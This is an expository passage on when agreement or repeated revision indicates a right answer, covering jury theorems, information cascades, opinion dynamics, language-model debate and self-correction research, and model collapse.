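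The US Department of Justice brought a separate case in North Carolina, where a federal judge approved its settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using other landlords' confidential data to calculate rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*. North Carolina's own case was still open at that point.

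Other landlords have since settled. Willow Bridge, a property manager in Dallas, reached a deal in the North Carolina lawsuit (Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*), and two landlords agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with the District of Columbia (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). These settlements don't establish whether the software raised rents, or by how much.

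They also leave open what the law can do about programs that raise prices without sharing anything. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements between competitors. The sellers in Baek and colleagues' model make no agreement and use only their own prices and sales, so a ban on sharing confidential data wouldn't stop them from settling at the monopoly price. Continuing price experiments, run independently by each seller, might prevent this, but a regulator would have to require them because firms earn more without them.

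## Does agreement among people or models show that an answer is right?

The sellers who ignored their rivals' prices could all end up at the same high price because they all made the same mistake. How strongly agreement suggests that an answer is right depends on how the agreement came about. It can be very strong evidence when people judged separately, but it may be worth little more than the first person's opinion if the others copied it.

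### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the French mathematician Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

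where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

If three voters each have a probability p = 0.6 of being right, the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 75% with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. As the group grows, the share of right votes approaches p, so the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 if p is above ½ and 0 if p is below ½. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

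A reliable majority is rarely unanimous. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61% of questions. The strength of the evidence depends on how many more votes the majority has. If 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 84.5%. The six dissenters cancel six of the majority's votes, and the remaining two give odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, the same as if only two advisers had been asked and both had agreed.

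All of this assumes that errors are independent. If 101 people repeat the verdict of one newspaper that is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 60% of the time, not 98%. Partial dependence also makes a majority less reliable. Suppose nine medical scans in ten are ordinary, and each AI adviser reads them correctly 85% of the time. The rest have a misleading shadow, and each adviser reads those correctly only 35% of the time. Each adviser is right on 80% of scans overall. But the majority of a very large panel gets nearly every ordinary scan right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy approaches 90% instead of 100%. Five such advisers agree on a wrong reading for about 1.2% of scans, compared with 0.03% for equally accurate independent advisers.

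A majority can be more accurate than its average member even when votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Ladha, who worked out when this happens. He also showed that a majority can become more accurate if different groups tend to make opposite errors.

A user who sees only the verdicts can't tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. But over many questions, too little disagreement is a warning sign. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time would all agree on only about 12% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues suggest that a panel's members probably share errors if they agree much more often than independence predicts, and easy questions or differences in ability don't explain it.

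### Information cascades

People can also lose independence by watching each other. In an information cascade, people copy those who chose before them and ignore what they know themselves. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed that a crowd can settle on the wrong choice this way even if everyone in it reasons correctly.

Suppose diners arrive one at a time and choose between two restaurants, A and B, each equally likely at first to be the better one. Each diner has a private tip that is right two times in three. She sees earlier diners' choices but not their tips, and she tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

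The first diner follows her tip. The second goes to the same restaurant if his tip agrees with her choice, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If A is better, the possible results are:

- both choose A, with probability ⅔ × (⅔ + ⅓ × ½) = 5/9
- both choose B, with probability ⅓ × (⅓ + ⅔ × ½) = 2/9
- they choose differently, with probability 2/9.

If the first two diners chose the same restaurant, the third copies them even if her own tip favors the other one. The first diner's choice offsets her tip, and the second diner's choice adds further evidence, though it is weaker because he may have tossed a coin. Since the third diner would copy them whatever her tip, later diners can't infer her tip from her choice. The fourth diner is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after that. If the first two chose differently, their tips cancel out and the third diner decides as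 if she were first.

A cascade eventually starts with probability 1, and the chance that it is wrong is (2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7, or about 29%. This figure stays the same however many people follow. If 101 diners had each voted according to their own tip before seeing anyone else's choice, the majority would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. In the cascade, each follower is right 71% of the time, hardly better than the 67% she would get by following her own tip. The followers see nothing that contradicts their choice, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

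A cascade is weaker evidence than its size suggests. A thousand people in restaurant A are evidence for it at odds of only 2.5 to 1, because the last 998 added no evidence. A diner whose tip is right three times in four has evidence at odds of 3 to 1, so if it favours B, she should choose B.

*The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning* (Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky, 2019) describes Smith and Sørensen's proof that, when prices are fixed, the crowd learns the truth if and only if private signals are unbounded, meaning that somebody occasionally has evidence strong enough to outweigh a herd of any size. If signals are bounded, a wrong herd can last forever.

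Arieli and colleagues found that price cuts by the unpopular firm break up a wrong herd only if customers with nearly the strongest possible contrary evidence are very rare. If there are many such customers, the popular firm finds it worthwhile to cut its own price to keep them. Everyone then buys from it, and an outside observer learns nothing from their purchases. In this model, the observer's belief about which product is better always converges, but the observer may never identify the better one.

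### Averaging opinions

In many groups, people hear each other's opinions repeatedly and can revise their own. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's previous opinions, including their own. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least through intermediaries, and people give some weight to their own previous opinion, the group converges to a consensus. That consensus is

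s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is person i's initial opinion and sᵢ is their influence. The influences add up to 1 and depend only on who listens to whom, not on who is right.

In 2010, Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson worked out when this consensus is accurate in a large group. Suppose initial opinions equal the truth plus independent errors that average zero. The consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest individual influence shrinks to zero. If all the errors have variance σ², the variance of the consensus is σ²(s₁² + … + sₙ²), where sᵢ is person i's influence and the influences sum to 1. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest influence, so the variance goes to zero when the largest influence does. If one person keeps an influence of at least c > 0 as the group grows, the variance never falls below c²σ².

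For example, suppose 101 people guess the weight of an ox, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 10 kg. If every guess counts equally, the consensus has a standard error of about 1 kg. Now suppose that one person is a leader. In each round, the other 100 each average their own opinion with the leader's, while she averages her own opinion with the mean of theirs. Her first guess then has a weight of ½ in the consensus, however many followers she has, and the standard error is about 5 kg. After ten rounds, the followers typically agree to within about 10 grams, so their guesses are much closer to each other than they are likely to be to the ox's true weight.

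Spreading influence evenly doesn't help with errors that people share. If everyone overestimates the ox by 30 kg, so does the consensus.

### When predictions feed back into opinions

People don't always converge when they talk. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which builds on DeGroot's, each person also stays partly attached to an initial view, so disagreement usually persists. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) adds a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them matching content. The content pulls people towards the predictions, people talk to each other, and the platform retrains on the opinions they then express.

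Suppose Ann opposes a law, with an opinion of 0, and Ben supports it, with an opinion of 1. When they talk, each settles halfway between their own starting view and the other's current opinion, so they end at ⅓ and ⅔. Now suppose a platform predicts their opinions and moves their starting views a fraction β of the way towards its predictions. The gap between them then settles at (1 − β)/(3 − β), which is 0.2 when β = 0.5, about 0.05 when β = 0.9, and approaches 0 as β approaches 1. For each β, the platform's predictions exactly match the opinions Ann and Ben settle on, but neither has learned anything new about the law.

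This loop can leave the group's average opinion, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged. Wu and colleagues prove that this happens if everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally easy to influence. But counting supporters would still give a misleading idea of how many people had reached the view themselves. They also show that the platform can spread opinions to people who ignore their peers, if it predicts those people's views from other users' data. Their results come from a deliberately simple model, in which every prediction moves opinions closer to it.

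People also influence how others interpret evidence. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models groups whose members share with each other both their beliefs and their expectations of what the evidence would look like if each hypothesis were true. In the model, members revise these expectations through conversation but not in response to evidence.

They use the example of a vaccination campaign. Suppose 80% of people are vaccinated and they account for half of severe hospital cases. The vaccine works, because if it had no effect, vaccinated people would account for 80% of severe cases. Realistic people expect a working vaccine to reduce that share to 50%, while demanding people expect it to fall to 10%.

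If the two kinds of people have equal influence and share only their beliefs, everyone becomes certain that the vaccine doesn't work. If they also share their expectations, they come to expect 25% from a working vaccine, which is close enough to the real figure for everyone to become certain that it works.

Sharing expectations can also lead a group to the wrong answer. Suppose demanding people have only a quarter of the influence over beliefs but three quarters of the influence over expectations, perhaps because they are popular commentators. The group would have reached the right answer by sharing beliefs alone. When its members also share expectations, they come to expect about 16% from a working vaccine, and the group reaches the wrong answer. In all four cases the group ends up unanimous and certain, so neither its unanimity nor its certainty helps to tell the right answers from the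 wrong ones.

### Debate among language models

Developers often ask several language models, or several copies of one model, the same question. They can take the majority answer right away or have the models debate first. In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and reasoning, then revises its own answer. This repeats for a few rounds before a final vote.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared the two methods on seven sets of questions, using five copies of a model and three debate formats. Voting without debate had the highest average accuracy, and longer debates were mostly worse:

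| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best debate format, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Best debate format, five rounds | 71.6% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the advantage of voting comes entirely from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and the two-round format that did best overall scored 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%. For Llama, voting still leads by about 2 points when the arithmetic set is excluded.

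Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model much like the patrol urn. An urn of balls represents each copy's belief, with one colour for each possible answer. In each round, the copy answers according to the proportions in its urn, then adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it sees from other copies. Choi and colleagues prove that if the copies whose answers it sees are, on average, as likely to be right as it is, a copy's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, a property that makes the process a martingale.

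Suppose five urns represent five copies of a model, and each contains six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. On average, three of the five answers are right, so adding all five to each urn in one round of debate leaves the expected share of right balls at (6 + 3)/15, which is still 60%. Debate also makes the copies less independent, because they all learn from the same five answers. As a result, a vote is right 68.3% of the time before the debate but only 67.5% of the time after one round.

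In this model, a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. When Choi and colleagues made copies keep any right answer they gave, Qwen's average rose to about 82%. That method requires knowing the right answers in advance. A practical version, in which copies kept answers that matched the majority, reached about 76%, slightly below simple voting.

Debate can also do worse than the martingale model predicts. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groups of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the vote in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The worst result was on a general-knowledge test, where a group with one Llama and two weaker Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%, although Llama alone scored 56%. On school maths problems, debate helped six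 of the ten groups. Many of the differences are small compared with the random variation between runs, but the consistent fall on common-sense questions is hard to attribute to chance. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up right answers after reading the other models' reasoning.

### What unanimity means after a debate

*From Debate to Decision* (2026) reports that, of the questions on which models disagreed at first, 14.2% had ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer after one round of debate, and 23.9% after three. The figure was 35% for law questions and 12% for maths. A developer who trained a model on the answers agreed in such debates would also be training it on the group's shared errors.

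The same work tested conformal prediction, which uses questions with known answers to decide how many candidate answers to keep for a new question. If more than one remains, a person reviews the case. The method flagged 82% of the unanimous errors. The share was highest in law, at 97.5%, but there the method often kept several answers even when the models agreed, so it probably also sent many correct answers for review.

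Agreement provides little evidence that an answer is right if nearly every dispute ends in agreement. In *AI Consilium* (2026), language models played the members of a medical team reviewing a shared report. For 1,836 reports, at least one member objected to the first version, and in 1,770 of these cases (96%) the team eventually accepted the report unanimously. With Qwen3.5-27B, every member objected at first, and the team still reached consensus in almost every case.

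*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studies medical panels that stop as soon as everyone agrees, so final agreement is 100% in every panel that converges. It therefore examines how each panel reached agreement. Useful signs include how many models agreed in the first round, how often the leading answer changed, and whether one alternative kept a supporter throughout. First-round agreement is the closest of these to Condorcet's vote, because the models haven't yet read each other's answers.

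### When debate helps

The martingale result depends on its assumptions. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under different assumptions, debate can reach the right answer more often than the initial vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the two results.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the difference into three parts: the gain from adopting a right answer that only a minority held, the gain from finding a right answer that nobody held at first, and the loss from turning a majority away from the right answer. The first gain requires that at least one model start with the right answer and that the others be able to recognize it.

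In one of their tests, four variants of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions and then debated for five rounds. The debate raised the share of questions that the majority got right from 72.3% to 76.3%. But the share that at least one variant got right fell from 84.0% to 76.3%. So on at least 7.7% of the questions, one or more variants started with the right answer and all four ended up wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether models respond to the quality of an argument or only to the number of supporters. They showed a model right and wrong explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The right explanations moved it further towards the right answer in all four combinations of model and question set. This contradicts the assumption that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. In another test, three messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from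 32.5% to 65.5%, but this is weaker evidence, because three messages supporting a wrong answer might be just as persuasive.

Ordinary debate averaged 74.8% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples, which used about the same amount of computation. Without the 60 questions on moral disputes, that lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. For OLMo-3-7B, debate led by 1.9 points overall but trailed voting by 3 points on a set of maths problems. Choosing variants that answered different questions correctly added another 1 to 2 points on average for both models.

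Debate therefore seems most useful when models have different information and can evaluate each other's arguments. Most of these experiments used small models, so stronger ones may be better at recognizing a right answer. Even so, someone who sees only a unanimous final answer can't tell whether debate led the group to the right answer or away from it.

### Peirce on truth

Scientists also argue until they agree, and some philosophers have defined truth as what such a process would finally settle on. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end.

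Peirce didn't think that every settled opinion was true. A year earlier, in *The Fixation of Belief*, he had written that people can settle their opinions by refusing to think about alternatives, letting an authority punish dissent, or adopting whatever seems agreeable to reason. He preferred science because its results depend on something that our opinions don't affect. He also accepted that people might agree on a falsehood for as long as the human race lasts. Their agreement wouldn't make it true, because further investigation would still have led to a different conclusion.

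His example was the speed of light. Astronomers measured it from the movements of planets and moons, while physicists used apparatus on the ground. As each method improved, the results came closer together. This agreement is good evidence that the result is right because the methods have different sources of error. Suppose two methods are each right 80% of the time, and each method's mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong values. If their errors are independent, both give the right value 64% of the time and the same wrong value only 0.4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right more than 99% of the time. If both relied on the same faulty clock, their agreement would be much weaker evidence.

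Peirce's definition is hard to apply to any actual consensus. A contraction has a stopping rule that bounds the remaining distance to the fixed point, but inquiry has no such rule. A scientific community whose views haven't changed for a century may have reached the final opinion, or it may not yet have made the observation that would change them.

### Reflective equilibrium

In ethics and logic, it is less clear what could serve as the measurements. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman argued that we justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting them to each other. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we won't give up. John Rawls applied this method to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium.

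For example, someone may believe that doctors should always save as many lives as possible, and also that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. These beliefs conflict, so she has to change one. She might limit the principle to cases where nobody is used merely as a means, then test the new version on other cases. She reaches a fixed point when her principles and judgements no longer conflict.

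No theorem guarantees that this process has only one fixed point. Another person with the same two beliefs might keep the principle and decide that killing the patient is permissible. Both people could end up with consistent views, so consistency wouldn't show which of them was right.

Richard Brandt raised a more basic objection in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). If our initial moral judgements come from prejudice or upbringing and have no credibility of their own, making them consistent doesn't give them any, just as removing the contradictions from a novel doesn't make it true.

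Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett gave an example in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, believing that tails becomes more likely after a coin lands heads several times in a row. Some would also accept the general rule that a long run makes the opposite result more likely. Their rule and their particular judgements agree, so they are in reflective equilibrium, but their inferences are still bad.

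### Replies to the objection

One reply is that these gamblers haven't reflected enough. Rawls distinguished a narrow equilibrium, between a person's own principles and judgements, from a wide one that also considers rival views and the arguments for them. Norman Daniels developed this idea in 1979 and included scientific background theories. If a gambler also believes that past tosses don't affect the next one, that belief conflicts with his rule. The reply works well here, but it depends on the gambler having at least one relevant belief that doesn't share the error.

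Stich and Nisbett suggested instead that a rule is justified if it fits the reflective equilibrium of the people we regard as authorities. This helps only if the authorities are right. Henry Coppée's *Elements of Logic*, a nineteenth-century American textbook, taught the gambler's fallacy as correct reasoning, so his students could have deferred to him as an authority and been wrong.

In 1981, L. Jonathan Cohen argued that our standards for good reasoning ultimately rest on people's own intuitions, and that the mistakes people make in psychologists' experiments are slips in applying sound principles. That may explain a gambler's hurried mistake, but it is less convincing when someone states the gambler's fallacy as a rule and defends it after careful thought.

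Daniels also answered the charge that initial moral judgements have no credibility. We trust observations in science partly because we have theories that explain why they are reliable, and we developed those theories while already relying on observations. He argued that it is too early to demand a similar explanation for moral judgements. But scientists eventually found such explanations, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone will ever find one for moral judgements.

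The gambler's rule about coins is much simpler to test. In 3,200 sequences of six flips, about 100 will begin with five heads. If the rule were right, clearly more than half of those should end in tails, but only about 50 will. Nobody knows of a similar count that would settle whether the surgeon may kill the patient.

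## Do language models improve by revising their answers or training on their own output?

A user can repeatedly ask a language model to check its own answer and try again. Each revision may correct a wrong answer or change a right answer to a wrong one.

Suppose that each round repairs 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. If a share a of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

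0.95a + 0.10(1 − a) = 0.85a + 0.10.

This rule has the same form as the heating loop's. It is a contraction with a factor of 0.85, and its only fixed point is 0.10/0.15, or 67%. A model that starts at 40% improves toward 67%, reaching 44%, 47% and then 50%, while a model that starts at 80% falls toward it, reaching 78%, 76% and then 75%.

Accuracy settles at two-thirds because, at that level, each round spoils as many answers as it repairs. When 200 of 300 answers are right, a round turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, so the total stays the same even though 20 answers change.

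If each round of revision corrects a share r of the wrong answers and changes a share s of the right answers to wrong ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + s). Revision raises accuracy only if the model starts below this limit.

### Measuring the two rates

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced measures of how often a model keeps a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used them to derive the formula

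accuracy after t rounds = U − αᵗ(U − starting accuracy),

where U is the limit r/(r + s) and α is 1 − r − s, or 0.85 in the example. They estimated the rates from one round of revision, for eight models and eight sets of tasks. They then plotted the predicted accuracy against the actual accuracy over five rounds and found that the curves matched closely.

Yang and colleagues also set the starting accuracy of one model, Llama3-8B, by choosing which answers it had to revise. Whether it started at 0%, 100% or in between, its accuracy converged to the same value. They call U an upper bound, but a model whose accuracy starts above U falls towards it. According to *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Liu and Meng independently built the same two-state model in 2026 and tested it on some proprietary systems.

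Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many wrong answers 29 open models corrected and how many right answers they spoiled in one round of revision. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters. The last row below is calculated by assuming the rates stay the same in later rounds.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions |
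|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Right after one round | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit | 65% | 87% |

The larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller one and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with so many right answers and so few wrong ones.

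In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models often became less accurate when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback. Zhang's counts suggest that this is still common among open models, though how common depends on the task. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on questions about whether a correlation implies a cause.

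The wording of the request also changes the rates. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to the reading questions with five different instructions for revising them. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it least. Compared with the neutral instruction, those that pressed the model to change its answer added more spoiled answers than corrected ones.

OLMo-3-7B, one of the models in the study, got 533 of 1,319 maths problems right both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The procedure kept the first answer unless the model called for a change, and it kept nearly all of them. It converged immediately, like the rule x → x, with accuracy still at 40%.

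Revising only some answers might work better. Zhang trained a classifier to decide which answers to revise, using features of the first answer such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, but revising selectively raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but revising selectively produced none of this gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show that the test questions were independent of those used to tune the classifier.

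### When the rates change

The two-state model assumes that the rates of repairing and spoiling answers stay the same in every round. Yang and colleagues found that the rates stayed nearly constant for Llama3-8B. However, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that over repeated rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but recognised fewer of their right ones, and eventually spoiled more answers than they repaired. If the share of right answers spoiled in each round rose from 5% to 10% in the first example, the limit would fall from 67% to 50%.

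The repair rate can also fall once a model has corrected its easy mistakes. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and hardly any after that. If it had kept correcting 20% of the remaining errors each round, it would have corrected 49% by the third. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and had corrected 68% and 61% of their errors by that point. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A forecast based on one round could therefore be too optimistic, especially for a strong model.

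### Abstracts that stop changing

A text can stop changing under repeated editing. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 edit 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each. Each round started from the latest version and used the same instructions.

At temperature 0, where the model nearly always chooses the most probable next word, the first edit changed about 6% of the text. Every abstract reached a version that the next edit left unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, which allows more randomness, 94% of the abstracts did so at some point, but only 56% stayed the same in the last round, so at least 38% had started changing again. When word choice is partly random, an edit may change a text that the previous edit left unchanged.

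The model had instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, which made the texts more likely to settle. A smaller test with 15 abstracts from 2020 gave similar results, so the settling isn't limited to recent abstracts, which language models may have helped write.

Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revision and final version of ten abstracts, and preferred the final version every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, average clarity rose from 4.0 to 4.7 and then 5.0, and conciseness from 3.9 to 4.2 and then 5.0. All three versions received full marks for technical accuracy.

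This is weak evidence that the final versions were better. The texts changed little after the first round or two, so the later jump in conciseness is surprisingly large. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and that evaluation by human experts would be a stronger test.

The procedure also makes some errors permanent. If the first edit changes "may reduce errors" to "reduces errors", later edits will probably keep the mistake, because they start from the new version with instructions to preserve all its claims. The text would stop changing just as quickly as if the first edit had been accurate.

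### Twelve rounds of improvement

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used tasks where they could check more of the results. They gave four models 50 problems each in programming, mathematics and scientific ideas, and asked them to revise each first answer 11 times. In each round, the model saw its previous output and a short request such as "improve it", but not the original task.

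In programming, the stronger models did best on the first attempt. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 90% of the problems at first, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth round. The programs grew longer but the meaning of the code changed little, so measuring the similarity between successive versions would have given little warning. The missing task description may explain part of the decline, because a model can't preserve a requirement it no longer has. Real programming tools usually keep the task available, so they may do better.

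In maths, by contrast, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7% to 41% over the twelve rounds, averaged over the different requests. It reached about 82% when the model was asked to explain each step in more detail, compared with 34% when it was asked simply to improve the solution. These scores are remarkably high for a small model on very hard problems. A Gemini model marked the answers against reference solutions, and it would be worth repeating the marking with another method.

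On scientific ideas, Llama came to repeat itself. By the last round, fewer than 9% of its phrases were new, and with one request its answer was more than 16 times as long as its first answer. Claude and GPT-OSS-20B kept producing new phrases, especially when asked for more originality. Asking for originality made the ideas more original in the early rounds, but they later became less practical.

### Loops inside a model

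Looped language models pass their internal state through the same layers several times before they produce each token (a word or part of a word). In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied each pass in eight of these models. They counted a token's state as settled if its last changes were less than a quarter as large as its first ones. They measured accuracy by how well each pass predicted the next token of a prompt.

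| Model | Tokens whose state settles | Accuracy over the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 98–100% | Rises from 45% to 62% and doesn't fall |
| LoopUS | 98–100% | Rises from 24% to 42% after one more pass, then stays level |
| Ouro-1.4B | 10–19% | Peaks at the third or fourth pass, then falls |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 40–62% | Usually best at the first or second pass, then falls |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because Ouro-1.4B-Thinking is Ouro-1.4B with extra training for reasoning. That training made the internal state settle more often, but the later passes made the Thinking model's predictions worse overall. They changed a correct first guess to a wrong one on 9.1% of tokens and a wrong first guess to a correct one on only 7.0%.

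These figures measure how well the models predict text, not how well they solve problems. A model trained to reason may get worse at predicting a prompt while getting better at answering it, so the later passes could still be useful. Olszowiec and colleagues also ran the Ouro models for six passes, although the models' developers had trained them for four.

Developers can train a model to converge to states that give accurate predictions. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that solve for a fixed point of their internal state and use it to make the prediction. Training changes the update rule so that its fixed points give good predictions on the training text. At three sizes, from 140 million to 770 million parameters, these models did better than standard models and other looped models.

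Diffusion language models can revise any part of a text in place, usually by replacing the tokens they are least confident in. In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave such models programs with one wrong token. After one round of revision by Dream-7B, 78% of the programs worked, but after four rounds 73% did, because the model often replaced correct tokens and left the wrong one. Two other models did better with more rounds. Training a small model on texts with visible errors taught it to give wrong tokens lower confidence, and it then repaired more programs.

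### Adding an outside check

If a perfect check accepted every right answer and sent every wrong one back for revision, revision could no longer make a right answer wrong. In the first example, accuracy would rise from 80% to 93% after ten rounds and approach 100% with more. Yang and colleagues observed this rise when they stopped revising each answer as soon as it was right, but that required knowing the right answers.

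Real checks cover only part of the problem. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026), a language model translates a puzzle into a logic program, and a solver runs it and returns the result. The model then either accepts the result or rewrites the program. Average accuracy across five models and seven sets of problems was 55% without revisions and 78% with them.

The solver was very good at catching programs that wouldn't run. On three sets of puzzles, revisions reduced the number of final programs with syntax errors from 360 to 18. But the number that ran and gave a wrong solution rose from 117 to 127, probably because fixing the syntax exposed other mistakes. A solver can compute exactly what follows from a program, but it can't check whether the program describes the puzzle correctly.

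The language model had to judge for itself whether to accept a result, and it was sometimes wrong. Of the results each model accepted, 5% were incorrect for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for DeepSeek V3. On one set of logic problems, revisions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 97.5% to 93.8%.

Program tests have a similar limitation. Suppose that each new draft of a program is right 30% of the time, is wrong but passes the tests 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If the model keeps writing drafts until one passes, the final program is right with probability 30/35, or about 86%. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some draft will pass, but only better tests or better drafts would make a passing draft more likely to be right.

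### Model collapse

Revising an answer does not change the model that wrote it. If developers train the next model on the answers, errors can also pass to that model. This may happen by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text written by language models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how repeated training on such output can make a model lose rare kinds of data first and later much of the remaining variety, which they called model collapse.

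A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how this can happen. Suppose we draw 100 samples from one, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 samples from that, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. The samples are slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the expected variance is 99% of the previous generation's. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original, and it tends to zero as the process continues.

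A typical run loses even more variance than the average suggests, because the average includes a few runs in which the variance happens to stay high. In half of all runs, the variance is below about 13% of its original value after 100 generations. Correcting the bias, by dividing by 99 instead of 100, keeps the expected variance constant. However, the variance in any one run still tends to zero with probability 1, because each generation multiplies it by a random factor, as happened with the physician's dose changes.

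The loop therefore converges to a distribution with no variety, and once every sample is identical, refitting changes nothing. The remaining value is typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean, because small changes in the mean add up over the generations. Each generation fitted its data as well as possible, but those data contained less and less information about the original distribution.

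### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't usually throw away old data. They found that if each generation of models adds its output to the original data and all earlier output, the errors stay limited.

The bell curve shows why. Suppose we start with 100 real measurements and, after each fit, add 100 samples generated from the fitted curve and refit to all the data. The first fit lowers the expected variance by 1%, as before. The second, to 200 points, lowers it by 0.25%, and the third, to 300, by 0.11%. These reductions shrink so fast that the expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original.

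Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the definition. After 100 generations there are 10,000 data points, but the estimated mean has a standard error of about 0.13 original standard deviations, compared with 0.10 from the 100 real measurements alone and 0.01 from 10,000 real measurements. Collapse has not occurred if it means a loss of variety or error that grows without limit, but it has if it means a failure to improve with more data.

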